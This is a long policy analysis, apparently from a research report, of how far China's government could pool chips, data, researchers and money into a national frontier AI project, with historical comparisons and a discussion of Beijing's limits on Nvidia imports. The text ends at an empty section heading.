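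Health records are the strongest case for a Chinese advantage in data. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with free access to the records of about 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. Graylin, who visited the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, calls data "the most underrated asymmetry" between China and the United States.

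He is probably right about medicine. At the same conference, the president of Ruijin Hospital presented a model based on data from 150,000 people over 15 years that predicted serious heart problems with an AUC of about 0.78. Given one person who later had such a problem and one who did not, the model would assign the first a higher risk about 78 per cent of the time. But this specialised model needs little computing power by frontier standards. As training data for a general model, 300 million records of 1,000 tokens each would come to 0.3 trillion tokens, about 2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and much of the text would be repetitive.

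Industrial data have similar limits. Readings from power stations and factory machines can help a model predict when a turbine will fail, but they do little to help it write software or prove theorems. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories and hospitals would gain much more from pooling data than one that wanted to overtake OpenAI.

### The National Data Administration and the data exchanges

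China set up the National Data Administration in October 2023 to get more use out of data held by government bodies and companies. It writes rules for sharing and selling data and promotes common standards. It also oversees the national computing network, though it owns neither the data nor the machines.

The agency's work plan for 2026, published on 19 May, gives AI training data a prominent place. *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026) lists six initiatives, including expanding basic data resources, improving quality and strengthening data labelling, which means adding descriptions or correct answers to raw data. The agency wants a set of model data sets good enough to train advanced AI and solve practical problems in industry. It also plans an "open, shared and secure" national market to move data between regions and out of the organisations that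 now keep it to themselves.

Shared, well-labelled data sets would help smaller companies most, since the leading developers already pay for their own. The plan would help a frontier project mainly if the agency paid for the difficult problems described above. The plan's emphasis on practical industrial uses suggests that helping such a project is not its main aim.

Local governments have tried to create markets for data since Guiyang opened the first big exchange in 2015. Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and many other cities followed. An exchange lists what sellers have, checks that they are allowed to sell it, and helps buyers and sellers agree on a contract. But most data sales still take place privately.

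The exchanges often let buyers use data without seeing it. A bank, for instance, can ask a government database about a customer's tax payments and receive only a yes or no. This protects privacy and suits credit checks, but it is of little use for pre-training, because a language model has to process the text itself. In principle, each data holder could train a copy of the model on its own premises and send out only the parameter changes, as distant data centres do with DiLoCo. But a hospital would then need hundreds of AI chips to train a trillion-parameter model, and a model can sometimes memorise and repeat the records it was trained on.

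### Why holders keep their data

It is often unclear who has the right to sell data. A hospital record contains facts about a patient, a doctor's judgement and readings from a company's machine, and the hospital stores all three. In December 2022 the central government tried to avoid the question by dividing ownership into three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. A hospital could then hold records while a technology company had the right to process them. The two would still have to agree on what each right covered and how to share the income.

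Privacy law is also a major obstacle to pooling data. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that passes personal information to another generally needs each person's separate consent. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. The law does not cover fully anonymous data, but removing names from years of conversations does not make them anonymous, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives.

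Officials risk more than they gain by releasing data. If a city data bureau releases transport records and a company builds something useful with them, the official who approved the release gains little. If the records leak, or turn out to include the movements of soldiers, he may lose his job. The 2021 Data Security Law imposes stricter duties on "important data", a category broad enough for a cautious official to refuse most requests. The central government could change this by ordering particular releases and accepting the blame for mistakes, though this would work better for data held by ministries and public hospitals than for data held by private companies.

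Data is also hard to price. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An AI developer can partly get around this by training a small model on a sample. But the sample may be better than the rest of the data, and the value of a data set also depends on what the developer already has. A seller must also consider that the buyer may use the data to compete with it.

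Distilling better American models has been an easier alternative to this bargaining for developers. The models' answers can replace some of the expert work and user data that Chinese organisations will not share with one another, at a fraction of the cost. But American companies can cut off this source by blocking accounts, limiting what their models reveal and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Chinese regulators may restrict it as well. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in September the Cyberspace Administration of China was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude.

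## The state's powers over AI companies and its record with mobilised projects

Companies, researchers and data holders all have reasons not to share what they have, so a pooled project would depend on how far the government could push them. Beijing can pressure an AI company in many ways without owning it. Most of these let officials stop a company from doing something, such as releasing a model or selling shares. Pooling requires a company to act against its own interest, for example by giving its chips to a rival's training run, and only a few of the government's powers can directly force it to do that.

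| Power | How officials could use it in a pooling order | Deepest pooling it could plausibly bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Party committees and small state shareholdings | Pass on the leadership's wishes and warn the board not to refuse | A consortium, if the founders go along |
| Model registration | Hold up a company's new products until it cooperates | A consortium of unwilling members |
| Data and security reviews | Suspend a service or block foreign investors | A consortium of unwilling members |
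| Procurement | Pay several companies to build one model and have ministries buy it | A consortium |
| State funds | Finance a joint company and its data centre | A merged laboratory, if the founders agree |
| Control of power and sites | Approve a few very large data centres and reserve them for the project | State direction of chips |
| Allocation of domestic chips | Tell Huawei which customers to supply | State direction of chips |
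| Emergency law | Requisition chips and buildings, and assign people to work | A merged laboratory |

A rental network needs none of this beyond the state's ordinary control of its own telecom operators.

### Pressure, money and chips

A company with three or more Communist Party members is expected to set up a party organisation. In a private company this body has no formal vote on business decisions, but its secretary can pass on requests that no ministry has put in writing. The state also buys small stakes that come with a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

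In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined the charters, contracts and regulations that connect the state to companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business. They found that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the business. A state director can report to officials and argue for a joint training run, but the other directors can outvote him.

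Registration gives officials more leverage. Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the Chinese public. Officials could, for example, delay DeepSeek's next model until the company agreed to lend engineers, and a few months' delay would be expensive in a price war. But the rules do not cover models a company uses only internally, so officials can block the sale of a model more easily than influence its training.

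Security reviews can do even more damage. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. The threat of such a review would probably get a company to join a consortium, but it would not make its engineers share their best methods.

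*US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was also weighing controls on AI companies' exports of model weights (a model's trained parameters), training data and chip designs. Such controls would help a national project keep its work secret, but they would not pool chips or people.

Officials often prefer to pay AI companies to follow national goals. Cheng and Lim found that local governments mainly use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to do this. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state supports domestic chipmakers through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that state-linked data centres should move away from Nvidia. The state could extend this approach to a consortium by dividing a contract for one model among several companies. However, state money has given the government little control over DeepSeek, and the richest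 companies have the least need for such funding.

Control of electricity and land would work more slowly. Yu notes that Chinese planners treat servers and power plants as parts of one infrastructure programme, so the officials who decide where a large data centre can go also help decide whether it gets enough power. They could concentrate new chips by approving three or four huge sites and refusing the rest, but the sites could take two years to build, and this would not move chips already in use.

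The state could pool computing power most quickly by directing the supply of new domestic chips, because officials would mainly have to persuade one company, Huawei. If Huawei sent one project all the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, the project would receive the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s, twice the estimated size of Horinger. DeepSeek and other customers would lose their orders, but nobody would have to give up chips they already owned.

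Beijing has already overruled companies' choice of chips by keeping out American ones they could legally buy. Lin describes this as a way to steer demand to Huawei. The intervention is better evidence than laws are that the state can direct which chips companies use, because the government accepted a loss of computing power to carry it out.

The state's broadest powers come from emergency law. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the legislature's standing committee can order mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Governments can then requisition civilian equipment and buildings, with compensation, and call up most adults of working age for support duties. In principle, these powers cover both chips and engineers. But mobilisation requires a public order from the president, which would alarm investors and alert foreign governments,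 so it would suit a war better than a secret research project.

### What happened to Ant and Manus

Beijing can act quickly against a large company, as it did with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, regulators halted Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised a record $37 billion. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.75 billion for making merchants sell only on its platform.

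The state could treat any AI company the same way, however big or popular, and every founder knows this. But it can halt a share sale without the help of the company's staff, while a joint training run needs hundreds of skilled people to work hard for months. The crackdown also damaged private companies' confidence, which Beijing later tried to restore. According to Lin, the government gave AI companies more freedom and softened its proposed rules for generative AI in 2023 after the industry objected.

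Manus shows that moving abroad may not protect a company from the Chinese state. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as market research with little supervision. It started in Wuhan and Beijing, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025 and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the parties to undo the deal. BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the NDRC's short statement did not name Meta.

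By then Meta had already integrated the business. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, says China had never used its foreign-investment security review to unwind a completed deal. Officials had also considered the rules on technology exports and data transfers, but those rules don't let them reverse a change of ownership. Unlike merger law, the security review did not require evidence of harm to competition or a published explanation, and the order gave no reasons.

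The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had also barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving China since March. That leverage probably helps explain how an order from Beijing could take effect at a company in Singapore.

The state's legal power to review investments is broad but applies only to foreign investors. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign investor can count as having "control" with less than half the shares if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full review has three stages and takes up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. The authorities can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it, and if they prohibit it, they can make the investor sell its shares. Beijing could use this power to stop American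 investors from gaining control of Moonshot, but not to order Moonshot to merge with DeepSeek.

In June, Manus's early investors planned to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By October it was operating independently again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that it had raised more than US$500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others.

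Manus's founders could not leave the country and its ownership was being renegotiated, which gave the government a convenient opportunity to start bringing private AI teams into a state laboratory. The government left Manus with private investors instead. So far, it has used its strongest powers to keep AI companies Chinese rather than to combine them. It might treat DeepSeek differently, because Manus builds agents rather than frontier models.

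### Who would be in charge

A pooled project would need one body that could overrule the others. The obvious candidate is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party set up in 2023. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. CSIS notes that the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's office, and that Ding also leads the group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to private companies working on "bottleneck technologies".

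CSIS thinks this double role gives Ding enough authority over resources for the commission to do more than coordinate rival agencies. That seems plausible for semiconductors, where the state already pays for much of the work. But leading AI companies depend less on research grants, and the commission has not publicly tried to combine those companies.

The state would still have to work through agencies with different duties. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the data centres and runs the foreign-investment reviews with the Ministry of Commerce. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecom industries. The Cyberspace Administration registers models, and another agency, SASAC, manages the state's ownership of China Mobile and China Telecom. A pooling order would involve all of them. Officials at one agency might think the project was urgent,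 while those at another worried about blackouts or a telecom operator's profits.

Beijing's earlier attempt to centralise science policy went badly. In 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed responsibilities from 15 other state bodies. CSIS says the extra administration overwhelmed the ministry, and in 2023 the government moved much of the work elsewhere. The commission has a narrower task and a more powerful leader, but in a national AI project it would face thousands of practical decisions about chips, staff and electricity.

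The provinces have their own aims. Yu calls the system "managed pluralism", in which governments provide the infrastructure and companies use it to compete. A governor who had paid for a data centre could comply with a pooling order by offering its oldest chips and keeping the best for local companies, and the commission would need its own engineers to detect this.

### Steering companies without seizing them

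In June 2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argued that Beijing is unlikely to take over China's leading AI laboratories except in extreme circumstances. According to the article, Beijing has little to gain from formal ownership because it can already influence companies through data rules, registration, procurement, computing capacity and partnerships with state-owned firms. It also argued that a takeover could ruin what makes a laboratory valuable.

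The article argues that compelling companies to take part would not ensure frontier performance, because good AI research depends on elite engineers, open research networks, quick product changes, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A laboratory that lost its best people and spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even if it had more chips than anyone else. The article expects the state to build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry, but warns that it could become too heavy.

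CSIS takes the opposing view that a determined leadership could order the chips into one place, and that the companies' objections hardly matter. On this view, a government that tolerated Ant's losses and kept out American chips its own companies wanted could also tell Alibaba and Tencent to wait.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different resources. Chips work equally well whether or not their owner cooperates willingly, but unwilling researchers can keep their best ideas to themselves. The Cairo Review's argument about performance is therefore persuasive against a merged laboratory, but it is a weak argument against giving DeepSeek a much larger share of Huawei's chip output.

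The article's argument about influence can also support the opposite conclusion. If, according to the article, Beijing can make a private laboratory "function like a national asset" without changing its name, then a lack of formal takeovers is weak evidence against pooling. Officials could direct most new chips to one company, lend it staff from public laboratories and tell it what to build, while its founder still owned most of the shares.

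Moving installed chips to one site would be hard. The government would need an empty complex almost as large as Horinger, with working power and cooling, to house 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. Technicians would have to dismantle racks all over the country, ship them and reconnect thousands of optical cables. Companies would lose the use of the chips during the move, and some chips would break. Sending new chips to one site and reserving existing clusters where they stand would usually be quicker.

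### The new whole-nation system and its predecessors

The Party uses the term "new whole-nation system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*) for mobilising state and market resources behind a chosen technology. In the old version, under central planning, ministries told factories and institutes what to do. The state still chooses the goal, but private companies now do much of the work and can profit from it. Lin reports that the current Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology.

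Past projects give some idea of when this approach succeeds. Two conditions matter particularly for AI: whether the participants knew in advance what they had to build, and whether they were competing to sell it.

| Project | Was the goal fixed and known? | Did participants compete in the product? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear weapons and satellites, 1950s to 1970 | Yes: other countries had built both | No | Success |
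| Chinese semiconductor funds, since 2014 | Partly: the chips existed, but kept improving | Yes | Mixed |
| Chinese EUV lithography, since about 2019 | Yes: ASML sells a working machine | Hardly: no Chinese company sells one | A prototype, but no working chips reported |
| Japanese chip research, 1976 to 1980 | Largely: smaller circuits and bigger memories | Yes | Success |
| *A Chinese frontier AI project* | *No: the frontier moves every few months* | *Yes* | *Not yet tried* |

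### Bombs and satellites

The nuclear and satellite programmes are the model that Chinese leaders most often praise. In 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could order any ministry to supply people or materials. By the official account, more than 900 factories, institutes and universities contributed to the first atomic bomb, which China tested in October 1964. A hydrogen bomb followed in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. China was very poor at the time and had no Soviet help after 1960.

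Central command was much easier in the bomb project than it would be in AI. The scientists knew that a bomb could work, because the United States had used two in 1945, and they could tell when they had succeeded. The participants were not competing for customers, and physicists could not leave for a rival that paid ten times as much.

Finishing late also matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. China's first bomb was useful even though the United States had thousands of better ones, because it could still deter an attack. A Chinese model that reached the 2026 American level in 2028 could do plenty of useful work, but it would not be a frontier model.

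### The chip funds

The semiconductor programme is a closer parallel to AI because it involves private companies and a commercial market. In 2014 China set up a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Local governments invested much more.

Some of the money produced strong companies. YMTC, which makes flash memory for storing data, started in 2016 and within about six years was making chips comparable to the world leaders'. State money also helped SMIC expand and CXMT enter the memory business. These companies had existing products to imitate and could buy most of their equipment abroad, at least until the controls tightened.

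Other investments failed. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory, with money from a district government. The company collapsed without producing chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked group that had borrowed to buy chip companies, defaulted on its debts in 2020.

Corruption added to the losses. In 2022 investigators detained several people connected with the Big Fund, including its general manager, Ding Wenwu. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

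This kind of oversight would be even harder for an AI project. An inspector can count a chip factory's working chips, but if a training run costs several billion yuan and the model disappoints, he would struggle to tell whether the director was dishonest, incompetent or unlucky. A director who feared prosecution would have good reason to copy a method that had already worked in America instead of trying a new one.

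### The lithography project

China's attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine is the closest thing it has today to a secret, state-run technology project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government wants it to produce one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

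The government runs the project and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Many of the key people had worked for ASML. Recruits received false names and identity cards, and recruitment programmes offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. Some Huawei employees sleep at work during the week and cannot use their phones freely. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus when they succeed.

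China has thus shown that it can assemble skilled people in secret, using money and strict control. This counts somewhat against the Cairo Review's view of compulsion. But the engineers are copying a machine, so managers can divide it into parts and keep each team from knowing what the others are doing. In a frontier AI team, the people who prepare data, write the training code and test the model need to talk to one another constantly.

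Progress has been slow even with a machine to copy. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. China should need less time because it knows the method works and can buy second-hand ASML parts. Its biggest difficulty is the optical system, since the mirrors take months to make and the project cannot obtain the ones that Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML. According to CSIS, Huawei was reportedly aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August 2026 that China's prototype had still made no chips.

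In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed another EUV light source with 90 per cent Chinese components. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while commercial machines use 250 watts or more. All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would need at least 16 times as long to expose each wafer.

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. The government could still meet its goal of working chips by 2028, because a machine can make a few chips long before it is reliable enough for a factory. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that announcing prototypes helps them attract money. A national AI laboratory would face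 the same pressure to show results, and could respond by training models to do well on published tests.

The head of Huawei's consumer business told foreign journalists in September that China was developing EUV lithography machines but still relied on older DUV ones, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

Coordination has produced its clearest results in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV machines. James puts planned output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. The leading Chinese machine still uses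 lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that the work needed "a central orchestrating power to bring this effort together". Chip factories have little reason to risk their output on unproven machines, but suppliers cannot improve machines that nobody uses. Huawei can solve this problem because it has money and buys the finished chips.

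Huawei could play a similar part in joining AI clusters, since it makes chips, networking equipment and software. It would be less suited to leading work on a joint model. It develops its own Pangu models and sells cloud services, so Alibaba would be handing its methods to a competitor.

### Japan's shared laboratory

Japan has shown that competing companies can pool research if they choose the right part of it to share. In 1976 its trade ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, which feared they would soon fall behind IBM. The project spent about 70 billion yen over four years, about 40 per cent of it from the government. Around 100 researchers from the companies and a government institute worked in a shared laboratory in Kawasaki, under a director from the institute.

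The shared laboratory worked on problems that all five companies had, such as drawing finer circuits and growing purer silicon crystals. The companies did most of the product-related work in their own laboratories, and then competed to sell memory chips. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market. Historians disagree about how much the project contributed to this, because the companies were also investing heavily on their own.

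Chinese AI companies could copy this division of work. They could jointly improve the software for Huawei's chips, methods for recovering from failures, and tools for training across distant sites, while each kept its own data and trained its own model. Companies would have much less to lose by joining this more limited consortium than one that built a single model. But in AI the shared work is harder to separate from the product. A better training method could improve a company's next model within months, whereas a better lithography method reached customers only after years of chip design.

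The Japanese researchers also had a stable target. Everyone expected memory chips to hold more data on smaller circuits, and the argument was mainly about how to make them. Japan's next big pooled project, the Fifth Generation project, lacked that advantage. From 1982 to 1992 it spent more than 50 billion yen on computers designed for logical reasoning, which its planners expected to be the basis of AI. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted them, and AI research moved towards other methods. A Chinese project that chose one design in 2027 and reserved most of the country's best chips for it would take the same risk.

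## How the answer depends on what the government wants

How far Beijing would pool the country's AI resources depends on what it wants from AI. It has at least four aims: to spread AI through the economy, to stop depending on foreign chips, to match or pass the American frontier, and to strengthen the army and the security services. These aims require different degrees of pooling and sometimes compete for the same chips.

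| Aim | Chips it needs most | Pooling that serves it | What it competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI through the economy | Inference chips, including old and weak ones | A rental network | Frontier training, when chips are short |
| Independence in chips | Domestic chips, even slow ones | State direction of who buys what | Any user who would do better with Nvidia |
| Matching or passing the American frontier | The best training chips, at a few large sites | State direction at least, and a consortium or merged laboratory as training runs grow | Services for users |
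| Military and internal security | A modest number under state control | None, unless the model must be secret | Companies' need for researchers and foreign customers |

Security uses probably take little computing power. One copy of a trillion-parameter model runs on about 20 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, so a thousand copies for the army, police and intelligence services would need 20,000 of these chips. That is about 7,000 H100e, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the computing power China will have at the end of 2026. Agents that search for software flaws around the clock could need many times more. The army can download the same open-weight models as everyone else, so it would need its own laboratory only if it wanted a better model than its rivals could download.

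Chinese AI companies also seem to do less military work than American ones. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in the arms industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA). Chinese military institutions do want good chips. A university with close ties to the Chinese army bought Nvidia H200 chips in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). One purchase is little evidence of how many chips the army uses.

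### Plans, speeches and money

The government's main AI programme, "AI Plus", aims to get AI widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025 to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

The 15th Five-Year Plan has a section on AI Plus and mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's forum. It also aims to make computing power cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. The plan only calls on China to "explore" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

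The plan also offers leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners, even on research projects that the state pays for, according to Ben Murphy of Georgetown University in the same forum. Companies would lose that freedom in a merged laboratory.

Xi Jinping has spoken about both frontier AI and everyday uses. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, and called for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software under China's control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he praised openness, but called for early warning of risks and said AI must always remain under human control. He did not propose creating one national laboratory for AI in either speech.

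Public money goes mostly to chips, data centres and the wider technology industry. The third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan, and the draft plan for a national network of data centres would cost about 2 trillion. The national AI fund has about 60 billion, not much more than the 50.5 billion yuan of capital spending by Alibaba alone from July to September (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The state is therefore paying for things that a frontier project would need, but it still leaves companies to pay for most of the work on models.

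### Whether Beijing is pursuing general AI

Many analysts conclude that Beijing puts applying AI ahead of building AGI. On this view, American laboratories are racing to AGI because they expect whoever builds it first to gain a decisive advantage, a belief Chinese officials do not share. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that the government has steered companies towards today's AI by telling them to upgrade existing industries and make good use of limited computing power. She calls official signals about AGI "tellingly sparse", though she finds it equally telling that there are any.

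In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Johnson (2025) argues that this is a misreading. He thinks the Party is pursuing both general AI and wide deployment, because deployment brings growth and public support while frontier research brings control over the technology. He traces the goal to a 2017 national plan that included research on general AI models. In 2020 the city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 it promised to explore "new paths" to AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month as Xi's speech to the Politburo.

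Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean merely general-purpose AI. Two of the local schemes Johnson cites, in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, were competitions for new applications. He also concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, and he describes parts of AI Plus as only "AGI-adjacent". Still, with so many institutes and plans, it is hard to argue that Beijing has no interest in general AI.

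Whether Beijing would pool its resources depends largely on how urgent it thinks general AI is. If China's leaders believed that the first country to build it would gain an irreversible lead, they might accept two years of poor AI services and angry companies to build it first. Johnson's documents don't express that belief. They present research and deployment as helping each other, which is a reason to fund both rather than sacrifice one for the other. What the government does when its aims conflict, as they do over Nvidia's chips, is a better guide to its priorities.

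### The Nvidia chips Beijing keeps out

Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025, while Washington still allowed some sales. That September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

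The government relaxed its position on Nvidia's H200 chips in July 2026. Companies could ask to buy a limited number if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. AsiaOne reports that the chips were for training and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said this was a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips and that Beijing still wanted self-sufficiency.

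By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and said it had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne reports that the company gave no reason. As of early December 2026, Beijing allows small purchases for training but has not approved large imports. If it did approve them, it could count on few chips beyond those in Hong Kong.

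There are three rough ways to estimate how much computing power China has lost because of Beijing's limits, counting an H200 as one H100e. The first and last assume that about 100,000 chips arrived, or 10,000 for each of the ten buyers Washington had approved.

| Method | Computing power kept out (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Grunewald's forecast of legal H200 imports in 2026, minus those that arrived | 380,000 |
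| H200s reported in storage in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Chips Washington had approved by May, minus those that arrived | 780,000 |

The first figure may be too low, because Grunewald might have allowed for some resistance from Beijing. The last is probably too high, because companies might not have bought every chip they had permission to buy. The middle one is the most direct, though it depends on two unnamed sources. A reasonable estimate is 600,000 H100e, with a range of 400,000 to 800,000.

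That is about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and it matters even more for training. At the start of the year, the good training chips in China totaled about 900,000 H100e, or 650,000 after adjusting for the Ascend 910C's inability to train with 8-bit numbers. H200s can do so, and 600,000 of them would have nearly doubled the country's training capacity.

Companies want the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

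### Why a planner might accept the cost

Washington might cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20 in 2025, so China has good reason not to build an industry around future Nvidia deliveries. But that risk is a poor reason to leave 600,000 finished chips in Hong Kong, because once installed in Chinese data centres they would keep working even after a cutoff, though repairs would be harder.

Protecting Huawei's sales is also a weak reason to block imports in the short run. Huawei and its Chinese rivals cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so blocking imports does not let them sell more this year. It may help over a longer period, because a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory that will open in 2029 needs to know that its customers won't all go back to Nvidia if relations with Washington improve.

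The best argument for requiring Chinese chips is that engineers will keep writing programs for Nvidia chips as long as they can get them. If they have to use Ascends, they will find faults and help to fix them. The government could get some of this benefit while giving up less performance by requiring Chinese chips for inference and reserving H200s for training, where the Ascends' weaknesses matter most. Officials also worry that American chips could contain hidden ways to track or disable them.

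These reasons make much more sense if the contest with the United States will last for decades than if general AI could arrive in two years and decide it. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is therefore fairly strong evidence that it does not see the frontier as urgent, although that treatment also fits Johnson's point that the Party wants control over every part of the technology. The exception for training chips suggests that officials do care about the frontier at least somewhat.

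Washington's November rule has pushed companies further towards domestic chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself. But they may not be able to get enough domestic chips, because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Three sources also expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. China may come to rely less on foreign chips partly because it has less computing power.

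### When Beijing might take harder measures

The Cairo Review lists five conditions that could lead Beijing to tighten its control over AI companies:

- A laboratory or model becomes indispensable, and its owner resists the state's guidance.
- A model contributes to a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, a biological threat or widespread unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
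- An American or allied laboratory passes a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control of computing power, for example because leading companies rely on clusters abroad.

The November rule has opposite effects on the third and fifth conditions. It threatens China's computing power, which gives Beijing a stronger reason to ration what remains. But it also forces companies to train more of their models at home, where the state can see and control the chips. If Beijing's main worry was that its best companies depended on data centres in Malaysia, the rule has partly addressed it.

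Even if one of these conditions were met, Beijing would probably start, according to the essay, by demanding access to models, restricting their use abroad, controlling who gets computing power and arranging partnerships with national laboratories. Controlling computing power would amount to state direction of chips. A merged laboratory might follow only if these measures failed, or if one company became both essential and unmanageable.

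### Mythos and a Chinese equivalent

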